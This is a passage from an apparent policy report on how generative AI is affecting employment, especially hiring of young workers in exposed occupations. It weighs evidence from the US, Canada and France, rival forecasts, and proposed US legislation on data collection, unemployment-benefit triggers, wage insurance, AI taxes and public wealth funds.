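| Share of college graduates | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Adjusting for interest rates makes little difference to the gap. The adjustment is imperfect because it relies on how occupations reacted to rate changes before 2020, and those reactions were strongest in manufacturing and construction. But the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked, which would be odd if rates were the main cause.

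Adjusting for education matters much more. It cuts the gap by half or more, and with all three adjustments the remaining difference could be due to chance. One interpretation is that something else hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic, so the unadjusted figures overstate AI's effect. The other is that AI is especially good at work people learn from textbooks, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's effect. The data aren't enough to tell which is right, so for firms followed since 2018 a fair summary is a gap of between 9 and 18 points, an unknown part of which is due to AI.

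Liya Palagashvili, an economist at the Mercatus think tank, also told a Senate subcommittee in July that some of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models came out, according to Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026). The payroll records partly support this. Early in the pandemic, exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed ones by mid-2020, and they have since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss had reversed the earlier gain by late 2022. A return to normal should have ended there, but exposed occupations lost another 17 points.

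A general shortage of vacancies could also hurt young workers most. When employers stop both hiring and firing, a 45-year-old accountant keeps her job, but a 22-year-old looking for a first job can't find one. Occupations exposed to AI often require a degree, so more of their workers enter at 22 or later and depend on current hiring, while someone who started in a warehouse at 18 is already employed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees, which suggests this is only part of the explanation.

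AI may reduce youth hiring even where it does none of the work. Rinehart suggested in testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that AI has changed job searches in ways that make it harder to match inexperienced applicants with employers. For example, if every applicant can send hundreds of polished letters, employers may trust letters less and rely more on experience. If a labour department found that this was the main cause of a fall in youth hiring, it would want to help beginners prove their skills and would have less reason to expect the jobs to disappear.

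The ADP figures also may not represent the whole country well. Firms in the sample tend to be larger than American firms overall, and few have under ten employees, so a job that moved to a small new company could look like a lost job. From 2022 to 2024, the American Community Survey, a large government survey, showed a gap of only 2.2 points between the most and least exposed jobs, which was within the margin of error. The ADP sample showed a gap of 13.2 points over roughly the same period.

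The two sources are much closer on office work. In professional, information and financial services, the gap was 23.1 points in the ADP data and 21.3 in the survey. They differ mainly on education, health care and public administration, and part of that difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey. The 19% figure is therefore more informative about the town's insurance office and accounting firms than about its hospital.

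### Evidence from Canada and France

*Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, a January 2026 paper by Statistics Canada economists Mehdi and Frenette, reported that employment had generally grown between November 2022 and December 2025, regardless of an occupation's exposure to AI. They distinguished exposed jobs that AI is likely to complement from those where it may replace people. They also listed other influences on the figures, including older trends, the recovery from the pandemic, an ageing population and trade tensions.

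This study's main finding concerns workers in general, and on that point it agrees with the American study, but the Canadian and American evidence differs on young people. A later Statistics Canada study found that employers had also hired fewer young people for jobs with little exposure to AI, and MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* took its headline from the agency's conclusion. But in the American payroll data, young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by 10%.

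Canada's economic slowdown may explain part of the difference. CSLS (2026), a Canadian research centre on living standards, found that youth unemployment reacts much more strongly to the business cycle than unemployment among prime-age workers. Young Canadians often work as cashiers or shelf stockers, and shops cut back on such staff when customers spend less. The centre also found that the slowdown couldn't fully explain how badly teenagers had done since mid-2024. But few teenagers compete for jobs in accounting or software, so the unexplained part is weak evidence of an AI effect.

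The Bank of Canada studied how easily people have found and lost work since 2019. It found that unemployed people have had more trouble getting jobs in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones, while workers have left or lost their jobs at about the same rate in both. The same pattern appears in the United States. But the comparison includes three years before ChatGPT, so generative AI can't be responsible for all of the change.

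The Banque de France, the French central bank, surveyed some 7,000 firms between late February and early April 2026, and Genre and Parpais reported the results. Two-thirds of those with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly in support functions such as administration. They expected it to raise productivity and have a moderately negative effect on employment over the next three years. These are expected effects rather than observed ones. Managers know their own plans, but they may be wrong about how well the software will work.

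The French Treasury concluded that researchers can't yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and adoption is still modest. Weaker hiring, in particular, reduces employment slowly. If a firm normally replaces 10% of its staff each year and cuts hiring by a fifth, its headcount falls by only 2% in the first year.

SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on young people's hiring in the United States and Britain. Together, the studies are good evidence that beginners are having a harder time in office jobs exposed to AI, but weaker evidence that AI is the main reason. They provide almost no evidence that AI has already put large numbers of experienced people out of work.

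### Rival forecasts and the next two years

Forecasters disagree more about how quickly these figures will change than about the figures themselves. Korinek warns that societies may have only a few years to adapt, because AI is improving quickly and may soon do most of what people do at work. Earlier technologies replaced particular skills, and workers moved to tasks that machines couldn't do. If AI learns those tasks nearly as fast as people can retrain for them, switching to them will offer workers little protection.

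Acemoglu puts displacement at about 10% within a decade. If that means a tenth of American jobs, about 16 million would be lost. That is a very large number, but most workers would keep their jobs and governments would have time to respond. Nextgov's *AI's impact on US workforce receives renewed legislative scrutiny* (2025) reports a somewhat lower estimate from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, that AI could displace 6 to 7% of the US workforce.

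The researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan hold a third view. They agree that AI will transform the economy and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that people and organisations will determine how fast the effects arrive. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system, for instance, still has to change its procedures and train its staff. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. On this view, forecasters cannot reliably predict next year's employment from a jump in test scores.

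The forecasts cover different periods, but each implies something about the next two years:

| View | What to expect by the end of 2028 | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Korinek: a few years to adapt | Experienced workers in exposed jobs start to lose work too, and total employment in those jobs falls | Experienced workers' employment keeps growing although most offices use AI for whole tasks |
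| Acemoglu: about 10% within a decade | Up to about 2% of jobs displaced, fewer if the pace builds up slowly | Losses several times larger, or hardly any |
| Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan: organisations set the pace | AI improves much faster than employment changes, with large differences between firms and industries | Job losses spread across many industries soon after each new generation of models |

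These are implications of the arguments, not published predictions, and some are hard to test. Korinek says that societies *may* have only a few years, so two years without much disruption would weaken the case without refuting it. Acemoglu's 2% would be about 3.2 million American jobs over two years, or roughly 130,000 a month. US employers have recently laid off or discharged about 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so the extra losses would be noticeable but easy to mistake for a mild slowdown. Unemployment would rise by less than the number of jobs lost, since many displaced workers find other jobs.

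In the payroll data, the employment gap for young workers grew by 4 points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that rate, it would reach about 28% by mid-2028. These workers make up less than 6% of the ADP sample, so even then the shortfall would be below 2% of total employment in the sample. A crisis of the kind Korinek fears would therefore require the losses to spread to older workers or grow much faster. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors write in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they don't know whether the pattern will accelerate, stabilise or reverse.

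Employment of people over 30 in exposed occupations is probably the most useful figure to watch. All three views are compatible with a weak job market for beginners, but only on Korinek's would we expect experienced accountants and programmers to struggle soon too. Distinguishing Acemoglu's view from that of Kapoor and his colleagues requires more detailed data, including which firms use AI and for which tasks, and the government collects little of it.

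Another effect is slower and would not show up at first in layoffs or youth employment. Justin Heck of Opportunity@Work, which promotes skills-based hiring, told the Senate subcommittee that a company that automates the demanding parts of junior jobs may be "dismantling the pipeline that produces its own future supervisors". A firm that stops training claims clerks in 2026 might not notice the shortage until it needs a claims manager in 2034. If Heck is right, two good years for experienced workers would be less reassuring than they seem.

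### Proposals for better data

GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* reviews six bills introduced in the House or Senate between March 2025 and March 2026: the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, the AI Workforce PREPARE Act, the Workforce of the Future Act, the AI Workforce Training Act, the Investing in Tomorrow's Workforce Act and the Economy of the Future Commission Act. Their two main aims are to measure AI's effects on workers and to support training. Members of both parties are concerned about these effects, but not every bill has sponsors from both. For example, three Senate Democrats introduced the Workforce of the Future Act, according to FedScoop.

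The Clarity Act, a bill from the Democrat Mark Warner and the Republican Josh Hawley, would rely on companies' own accounts of how AI affects their workforce. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Is AI Killing Jobs?*, covered employers would report every quarter how many layoffs, new hires, retrained workers and unfilled positions were "substantially" due to AI. The Labor Department would publish the results and analyse the net effect twice a year. Counting unfilled positions improves on layoff announcements because most of the change so far has been in hiring.

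But a company may not know the answer. Suppose ten clerks retire from an insurer and it hires only six replacements. AI now drafts its letters, but the insurer has also lost customers and closed a branch. Honest managers could attribute anywhere from none to all four of the missing jobs to AI, and less honest ones could choose whichever number made the company look better. If an employer abolishes a post before advertising it, as in the town, it is unclear whether there is an unfilled position to report. GovAI also questions whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI or identify the workers it is likely to displace.

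The PREPARE Act relies more on government statistics. Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced it in December 2025, and its supporters include John Hickenlooper, a Democrat. It would add questions about AI to federal surveys, set up a research hub at the Labor Department and let the department hire AI experts. The department would also track how workers move between affected jobs and develop tests of which tasks AI can automate. Nextgov reports that the bill also provides for prize competitions for such tests and for forecasts. Prizes would give forecasters a reason to make predictions precise enough to check, which few have done so far.

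A weaker part of the bill would make employers disclose whether AI was a factor in a mass layoff, as New York already does. Such a rule is simple to write, but it covers the type of job loss for which researchers have found the least evidence. Employers that keep their staff but stop hiring would have nothing to disclose. House members who have drafted a broader federal AI law propose a similar rule, along with better data and forecasting, in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

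Other proposals rely on voluntary participation. The PREPARE Act would encourage companies to share data on how they use AI, and Warner's Workforce Transparency Act would create a voluntary federal programme for AI developers and users, according to American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*. Developers have information that no employment survey can supply, such as whether customers have started handing whole tasks to AI. However, a company that has used AI to avoid hiring 500 people has little reason to disclose it, so the companies that take part may differ from those whose data matters most.

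Witnesses at the July hearing suggested less visible changes that might achieve more. Carol Rogers, who directs the Indiana Business Research Center, asked for standard definitions. Without them, one survey may count a firm as an AI user because an employee once tried a chatbot, while another may count only firms that have rebuilt a process around AI. Palagashvili proposed linking firms' survey answers to their actual hiring and wages, and adding each worker's occupation to the wage records that employers already file. She also wanted a timely count of new one-person businesses, since people who can't find a job, or no longer want one, may start working for themselves.

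Of these, adding occupations to wage records would probably help most. Brynjolfsson and colleagues say that the ideal data would cover all employment, be updated frequently, and include each worker's age and occupation. They rely on a private payroll company's records, which they can't publish, although they release monthly results by occupation on a public dashboard. Employers already report each worker's wages to state unemployment insurance agencies, generally every quarter, but most states don't require them to report occupations. If states did, and the agencies added workers' ages from other government records, a labour department could see whether employment of young insurance clerks was falling across the state or only among one payroll company's clients, and whether the clerks who left had found other work.

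Employers would have to classify every job, and many would do it badly. Even ADP, which has a commercial interest in good records, lacks job titles for roughly 30% of the workers in the Stanford sample. Linking the records to surveys of AI use would raise the same problem as the insurance offices, because firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't. A fast-growing firm may buy AI and hire more people in the same year, which would make the software appear to create jobs. Researchers could get closer to an answer if some large employers introduced AI at randomly chosen branches first and allowed researchers to compare hiring across branches for a year or two. None of the descriptions of the bills mentions such trials.

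## Preparing measures before the disruption is certain

Better wage records would take years to build, and economists might still disagree about how much AI contributed to a fall in hiring. Legislators therefore have to decide what to do about economic disruption before they know how large it will be. They can act now, wait for clearer evidence, or pass a law that takes effect only if conditions become bad enough.

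Acting now makes most sense for measures that would be useful even without disruption from AI. Uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers today, according to Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation*. One such measure is upgrading the software that states use to pay unemployment benefits, which would help in any recession. Anthropic (2026) points out in its *Economic Policy Framework* that many states still run old systems that were overwhelmed during the pandemic and took months to deliver emergency benefits. A large programme of public jobs is harder to justify in advance, because it costs money whether or not AI has put anyone out of work.

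Waiting lets legislators design a response to the problem they have, but help may come late. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress had to vote repeatedly to continue extended unemployment benefits. It once let them lapse when unemployment was nearly 10%, as Senator Bennet (2024), a Colorado Democrat, noted in a fact sheet supporting automatic extensions.

*Contingent legislation* is law that takes effect only if a stated condition, called the *trigger*, occurs. The Supreme Court accepted the technique in *Field v. Clark* (1892), which concerned tariffs that the president could impose if other countries treated American goods unfairly. Unemployment insurance has worked partly this way since 1970. When unemployment in a state is high enough, the Extended Benefits programme provides up to 13 or 20 extra weeks of payments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*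 (2016).

LawAI, which published Curl and Rozenshtein's guide, has proposed a broader strategy called "Radical Optionality". Governments would invest heavily now in their ability to respond later, through means such as information, expert staff and legal powers, while holding off on restrictive rules they may not need. This resembles a financial option, where a buyer pays a small sum now for the right to make a larger purchase later. A labour department could follow the strategy by testing its payment software and drafting claim forms without paying any extra benefits.

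A proposal from Harvard applies contingent legislation to AI: legislatures pass laws now that take effect only when set conditions are met. A condition can be an AI capability or a change in the economy. For example, a law might take effect when an AI system can complete 80% of a standard set of accounting tasks. That could happen before any accountant loses work, which leaves time to prepare, but it could also be a false alarm, as Hinton's forecast about radiologists was. Unemployment is a later but more reliable sign of damage, so it is probably the better trigger for benefits, which states can start paying within weeks if their systems work. Measures that take years, such as expanding colleges, need an earlier signal, even at the risk of some false alarms.

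A later Congress can repeal an automatic trigger just as it becomes expensive, but if the law is passed early, opponents would need a majority to stop the benefits. After 2008, it was supporters of longer unemployment benefits who needed a new majority for each extension.

### Making workers prove why they lost a job

A law can also set a condition that each worker must meet to receive help. The United States did this for sixty years with Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), a programme for people who lost their jobs because of foreign trade. Congress created it in 1962, reasoning that a country that gains from cheaper imports should compensate the workers they harm. The same reasoning applies easily to workers who lose their jobs because of AI.

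Beyond ordinary unemployment insurance, TAA paid for training, supported people while they trained, and helped with the cost of moving. But workers first had to show why they had lost their jobs. Typically a group of colleagues or their union filed a petition, and an investigator from the Labor Department asked the employer, and sometimes its customers, about imports. Under the strict test in the 1962 law, no workers qualified until 1969. Congress loosened the test in 1974, but some workers still didn't qualify. In the early 2000s the department turned away programmers whose jobs had moved abroad, because it did not count software sent electronically as an imported "article". The department dropped that position in 2006, after some of the programmers had sued.

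The economist Benjamin Hyman estimated that Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 in total over ten years. Petitions went to investigators more or less at random, and some investigators approved more of them than others, so Hyman could compare workers who happened to get lenient investigators with those who got strict ones. An earlier evaluation for the Labor Department had found that participants earned less over four years than similar unemployed people. Hyman's comparison is stronger because the earlier one could match people only on recorded characteristics. His study also covers the years after training ended. The program therefore probably helped workers, but a worker's chance of getting into it depended partly on which investigator handled the petition. The department has approved no new groups of workers since July 2022, when its authority to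 do so ran out.

Proving that AI caused job losses would be harder than proving that imports did. Customs officials record imports, but software that drafts letters leaves few records outside the company, and even honest managers may not know which jobs it eliminated. An investigator would still have to decide, and the workers would wait months for the decision. The town's young people could not file a petition because they never had the jobs.

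The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* argues for better support for people who lose a job for any reason. The obvious objection is the cost, because most of the money would go to workers whom AI had not affected. A programme limited to workers displaced by AI would be cheaper, but only if officials could identify them quickly and accurately. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), the US programme for workers who lost jobs to trade, suggests that officials can't, even though trade is easier to observe as a cause than AI.

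### Benefits, wage insurance and training

Unemployment benefits replace part of workers' pay while they look for a new job. In October 2026, Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, released a draft bill that would make these benefits larger and longer-lasting. The *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026) would require states to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and to replace 75% of a worker's earnings in their best recent quarter, up to a state maximum. A clerk who earned $50,000 a year, or $962 a week, would get about $721 a week, or $18,750 over 26 weeks, if the state maximum allowed it.

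The evidence for unemployment benefits is fairly good. Anthropic cites research showing that families cut their spending sharply when benefits run out, and that the long extensions after 2008 and during the pandemic did little to discourage people from looking for work. Older research found a somewhat larger effect. The economists Lawrence Katz and Bruce Meyer estimated in 1990 that each extra week of available benefits lengthened unemployment by 0.16 to 0.20 weeks, so 26 more weeks of benefits would add four or five weeks of unemployment. That is a real drawback, although some people may use the time to find a job that suits them better.

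Longer benefits don't help people who never qualified for them, so Wyden's bill includes a jobseeker's allowance. An earlier version, Senator Bennet's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), set the allowance at $250 a week for 26 weeks and covered self-employed people and first-time jobseekers. The forty young people in the town could receive it without anyone having to explain why the vacancies disappeared. At that rate, paying all forty for the full period would cost $260,000.

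The main objection to relying on unemployment benefits is that they are meant for people between jobs and are of limited help if the jobs don't come back. *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* (Monroe, 2026) concludes that widespread job displacement would also require other policies.

Wage insurance is for people who find work again at lower pay. Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) offered it to workers aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year. The government paid half the difference between the old and new wages for up to two years, up to a total of $10,000. A clerk who went from $50,000 to $36,000 would have received $7,000 a year and reached the limit after about 17 months.

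Eligibility began at 50, so Hyman and two colleagues could compare workers on either side of that age. According to Anthropic, the US evidence suggests that wage insurance gets people back to work sooner and pays for itself through lower benefit payments and higher income tax. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging. Critics worry that the subsidy pushes people into the first poor job they find and lets employers pay less. The best evidence is also limited to workers around 50, but the signs of an AI effect are strongest among people under 26, many of whom have no previous salary to insure.

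Training is meant to move people into occupations with more vacancies. Anthropic describes the evidence on traditional government programmes as mixed, but notes that shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. Many of those courses select applicants for basic skills and motivation, so they might help other people less. Planning training also requires a forecast of what AI will be able to do, because training helps little if AI learns the new work nearly as fast as people do, as Korinek fears.

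A House bill from Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, would give companies a tax credit for 30% of what they spend on teaching their staff to use AI, up to $2,500 per employee a year. A company that spent $5,000 on an employee would get $1,500 back. Some companies would have paid for the training anyway, and people without an employer would get nothing.

### Taxes on AI and funds that share its profits

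Taxes on AI have two easily confused purposes, raising money for displaced workers and making it less attractive to replace people. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to do both. His bill would tax large AI companies to pay for a Work Protection Administration, according to *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). The agency would give grants to states, cities, unions and others to create jobs in areas such as housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

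A proposed bill would tax companies on the revenue from their AI products or on the value of the *tokens* they sell, whichever produces more tax. Tokens are the small pieces of text or other data that an AI model processes. The rates would start at 2% on tokens and 3% on revenue while unemployment is 5% or less, and would rise with unemployment (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

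At those rates the bill would create few jobs. Suppose taxable AI revenue came to $200 billion a year and each public job cost $60,000. A 3% tax would raise $6 billion, enough for 100,000 jobs. Paying for a million jobs would take a 30% tax, and at that rate companies might use less AI or buy it abroad.

The starting rates would also have little effect on an employer's choice between people and software. An employer and a clerk on $50,000 together pay $7,650 a year in payroll taxes. If AI costing $10,000 replaced her, a 3% tax would add $300. A much higher rate would have more effect, but a hospital that used AI to help its nurses and dismissed no one would pay it too. Bill Gates supports taxing tokens and robots because he thinks the present system "nudges you toward replacing people with machines". On these figures, a payroll tax cut would do more to reduce that incentive than a 3% tax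 on AI.

Casar's bill treats *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run, differently. The company that uses such a model pays the tax, but only if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs. A company that had cut staff for several reasons would have to work out whether the tax applied, and tax inspectors would face much the same question as TAA's investigators.

A bill from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, would tax digital advertising revenue, AI use and the "excess profits" of AI companies, and put the money into an AI Horizon Fund. According to Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026), the bill would raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of pay for 26 weeks, support small businesses, and fund paid routes into jobs that rely on human judgment and physical presence. The Treasury would advance the fund $30 billion, which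 the fund would repay over time. If the fund spent all of that on benefits of $500 a week, it could support about 2.3 million people for 26 weeks.

The advance matters because the taxes may bring in little at first. Advertising revenue already exists, but it is not closely tied to displacement and tends to fall in recessions. Kelly's office did not respond when the newspaper asked how much the taxes would raise, and the bill had no co-sponsors. Its supporters outside Congress include the Teamsters union and Erika McEntarfer, a former commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, according to Senator Mark Kelly's *Make AI Work for Americans Act* (2026).

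In a bill separate from his benefits bill, Wyden would impose an excise tax on data centre operators and end several of their tax breaks, partly to fund help for workers, according to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026). Data centres are hard to hide, which makes the tax easier to collect. But they also run payroll systems, online shops and video services, so some of the cost would fall on businesses unrelated to AI.

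A public fund could share AI's profits more directly. In June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill that would make the largest AI companies hand over half their shares to such a fund as a one-time tax. The fund would pay dividends to taxpayers and spend on education, health care and housing, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A summary of the bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, cites as a model the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has over $89 billion and paid every Alaskan $1,000 in 2025.

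Alaska has fewer than 750,000 people, though. If the government's half of the AI companies were worth $2 trillion and the fund paid out 4% a year, it would distribute $80 billion, or about $235 for each of 340 million Americans. That would not replace a salary, although the payment would grow if the companies did. The fund would also raise the most money when AI is most profitable, whatever has happened to wages. But half-ownership would give the government a financial reason to regulate the companies leniently, and investors might put less money into new ones if they expected to lose half their shares.

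### How far away 8.5% unemployment is

Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reported that benefits under Wyden's bill could last 52 weeks once unemployment reaches 8.5%, compared with up to 26 weeks now. The 2025 version would have added 52 weeks to the regular 26 at that rate, for a total of 78, and provided a total of 52 weeks at 6.5%. Wyden's office describes the new bill as building on and expanding the old one, so the 52 weeks Blake reported may be the extension rather than the total.

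In early 2026 the official unemployment rate was about 4.3% in a labour force of roughly 170 million, so about 7.3 million people were unemployed. At 8.5% there would be 14.45 million, so another 7.1 million people would have to be out of work and looking for it. Each tenth of a percentage point in the starting rate changes the increase needed by 170,000. The table uses the steps in the 2025 version.

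| Unemployment rate | Additional unemployed people | Extended benefits | Total with 26 regular weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 2.0 million | 13 weeks | 39 weeks |
| 6.5% | 3.7 million | 26 weeks | 52 weeks |
| 7.5% | 5.4 million | 39 weeks | 65 weeks |
| 8.5% | 7.1 million | 52 weeks | 78 weeks |

Paying one million people an assumed $500 a week for 26 extra weeks would cost $13 billion. If three million people used all the extra weeks, the cost would be $39 billion, and a 52-week extension would double both figures. In a state where the existing programme already adds 20 weeks, the 26-week extension would add only six weeks, at an extra cost of $3 billion per million people. The assumed $500 is low, since 75% of a $50,000 salary is $721 a week.

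The 2025 version uses a three-month average, which prevents a single odd month from triggering large payments but also delays them. If unemployment rose from 4.3% by 0.2 points every month, which would be a serious recession, the average would reach 5.5% in the seventh month and 8.5% only in the twenty-second. Workers who lost their jobs at the start would use up their regular benefits after about six months, just before the first extension.

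Bennet and Wyden dealt with this by adding a second trigger. The first 13 extra weeks also become available when the national average is at least half a point above its lowest level of the previous year. In the same recession, that would happen in the fourth month. But a slow rise would not set it off. If unemployment rose by 0.04 points a month, the increase over a year would be 0.48 points, just under the half-point threshold, and the average would take about two and a half years to reach 5.5%. The shortfall among young Americans in exposed occupations, which would add only about 0.01 points a month, would never set off either trigger by itself.

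Triggers also depend on the agency that produces the statistics. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer as head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics after weak jobs figures. That autumn a government shutdown interrupted the household survey, and the bureau never published an unemployment rate for October. A law that ties billions of dollars to the unemployment rate should specify what happens when a month's figure is missing and make it hard for a president to pressure the agency.

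### Losses that a national rate misses

Suppose AI takes over much of the back-office work in a state with a labour force of 3 million, and unemployment there rises from 4.3% to 10%. That adds 171,000 unemployed people but raises the national rate by only 0.1 points. Under a purely national trigger, the state's workers would get nothing extra. The 2025 version avoids this by letting either the state or the national rate activate the trigger.

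A state average can hide a local collapse in the same way. If unemployment in a city with 200,000 workers rose from 4.3% to 12%, the rate for that state would rise by about half a point, to 4.8%. Job losses in one occupation may also be spread across the whole country. Suppose 1.5 million people work as bookkeepers and claims clerks, and a third of them lose their jobs and can't find others. The national rate would rise by 0.3 points, to 4.6%, with similar small rises in most states. Half a million people with the same unwanted skills would be competing for the remaining jobs without any trigger having taken effect.

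Legislators could choose other triggers, each of which misses something:

| Trigger | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| National unemployment rate | A general slump | Misses the state, the city and the clerks |
| Rise in the national rate within a year | A fast slump, early | Misses slow change |
| State unemployment rate | The state | Misses the city and the clerks |
| Local unemployment rate | The city | Local estimates are less precise |
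| Employment in an occupation | The clerks | Most states don't collect the data |
| Length of a person's own job search | Anyone, anywhere | Costs more in good times |

A trigger based on falling employment in an occupation would fit AI best, because exposure to AI differs so much between occupations. Workers would have to prove less than they did under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), since a clerk would have to prove what her job was but not why she lost it. People would still dispute who counted as a clerk, and states would first have to add occupations to their wage records. Employment in an occupation can also fall because people leave for better jobs, so the trigger should also require a rise in unemployment among people who used to work in that occupation.

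Basing extended benefits on how long a person has been searching would require no new data. A state could pay everyone who is still looking for work after 26 weeks for another 13, whatever the unemployment rate. But that would give up much of the saving that makes contingent legislation attractive, and it would prolong searches more in a strong economy than in a weak one. The most practical design for now is probably the 2025 version, in which any one of several national and state measures is enough to trigger payments. An occupational trigger could be added once the data exist.

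None of these measures would detect a fall in pay. If all the clerks found work at two-thirds of their old wages, unemployment would hardly change.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

In its June 2026 framework, Anthropic proposes different measures for different unemployment rates. At about 5%, it proposes wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that move staff into new roles, and investment accounts for all Americans. At about 10%, it prioritizes longer unemployment benefits, with help for people who have used them up and for new entrants who can't find work. If unemployment rises above historical peaks, it expects the country to need lasting income support and new taxes. It lists basic income, public funds, and taxes on AI use, capital gains or consumption as options but endorses none of them.

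Anthropic's unemployment levels are planning scenarios that a legislator would have to turn into rules. The gap between 5% and 10% unemployment is about 8.5 million people, and Wyden's benefits would increase at several points within it. The town's young people might get a jobseeker's allowance under Wyden's proposal at any unemployment rate, but Anthropic places the equivalent help in its 10% scenario. Anthropic does warn that pay and job quality can decline while people keep their jobs, and it wants governments to track wages and labor force participation as well as unemployment.

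The investment accounts have to start early because they grow slowly. A deposit of $1,000 that earns 7% a year is worth about $1,400 after five years and $3,400 after eighteen. Anthropic acknowledges that the accounts would not cushion losses that happen soon. It also expects to phase out some of its early measures if demand for human work falls permanently, because those measures could tie income more closely to having a job.

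OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, published in April 2026, presents its proposals as early ideas for discussion. It suggests a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, a shift of taxation from work towards capital, and trials of a shorter working week at full pay. It also proposes temporary benefits that would expand automatically when measures of displacement passed preset thresholds and shrink as conditions improved. This is contingent legislation, and its effect would depend almost entirely on which measures and thresholds Congress chose.

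| Plan | When it takes effect | Main help for workers | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyden | Higher minimum benefits at once; more weeks as unemployment rises | Longer benefits, a jobseeker's allowance, income while retraining | Existing unemployment taxes, federal budget, data centres |
| Casar | At once; tax rises with unemployment | Public jobs | Large AI companies, some users of open-weight models |
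| Kelly | At once | Higher benefits, paid routes into new jobs | Advertising and AI companies, after a $30 billion advance |
| Anthropic | In stages, at about 5%, 10% and record unemployment | Accounts and wage insurance, then longer benefits, then lasting income support | Undecided |
| OpenAI | Temporary benefits at preset thresholds | Wider safety net, public wealth fund | More tax on capital |

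Wyden's bill is the most developed on benefits, but it shares some of TAA's problem. Its Transition Wages programme would support workers displaced by technological change for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain, so someone would have to decide which workers lost their jobs for that reason. All three Democrats' bills would have to pass a Congress that Republicans control.

Both companies have a financial interest in how governments respond. They earn more when businesses use more AI, and a generous safety net paid for by the general public could reduce opposition to AI use at little cost to them. A tax on tokens would reduce their sales, whereas a consumption tax would fall on everyone. Accounts or funds that hold AI shares could raise demand for those shares and give millions of voters a reason to want the companies to do well. Some critics regard such proposals as a way to avoid regulation.

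This interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and some of them run against it. Anthropic would support rules that slow displacement if unemployment reached about 10%, provided the rules applied to every company. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, it also offers to help fund the responses it recommends. So far it has committed $200 million to policy research and $150 million to a fellowship programme. At $500 a week, that $350 million would support about 27,000 people for 26 weeks. The research may prove more valuable than that, but a company that sells AI should not choose the people who judge whether policies for displaced workers are succeeding. Osmonbekov reported that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic replied when *Fortune* asked whether they supported the taxes and public-ownership schemes before Congress.

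## Choosing which institution decides

A single policy can involve several decisions that suit different institutions. Suppose the United States taxed AI companies to pay for longer unemployment benefits when unemployment rises. Somebody would have to set the tax, calculate the unemployment rate, decide whether an unemployed clerk qualifies, and hear her appeal if she is denied. Congress should set the tax, but it would be a poor judge of the clerk's claim, and it shouldn't calculate the unemployment rate, because that rate determines how much it has to spend.

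Five criteria help match a decision with an institution. *Legal power* means that a constitution or statute allows the institution to decide the matter. *Democratic authority* means that the people who decide answer to voters, directly or through whoever appoints them. The institution also needs *information* about the problem, enough *speed* to act before delay does serious damage, and the *ability to pay or compel* so that its decision is carried out.

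Legal power comes first, because an institution that lacks it will lose in court however much it knows. The importance of the other criteria depends on the decision. Democratic authority matters most for a tax, which takes money from some people to benefit others, because expertise can't establish how much taxpayers ought to give up. Whether a hiring tool rejects more women than men is a question of fact, so expertise matters more than democratic authority in answering it.

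The table applies the criteria to American institutions. It includes AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models for dangerous abilities, and citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen members of the public study a question and make recommendations.

| Institution | Legal power | Democratic authority | Information | Speed | Ability to pay or compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
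| Courts | Disputes under existing law | Indirect | Detailed, but about one case | Slow, except for emergency orders | Can compel but can't raise money |
| Regulators | Whatever statutes give them | Through the president and Congress | Good in their own field | Often years for a new rule | Can compel and seek penalties |
| Congress | Broad, including taxes and spending | Direct | Mostly from others | Usually slow | Both |
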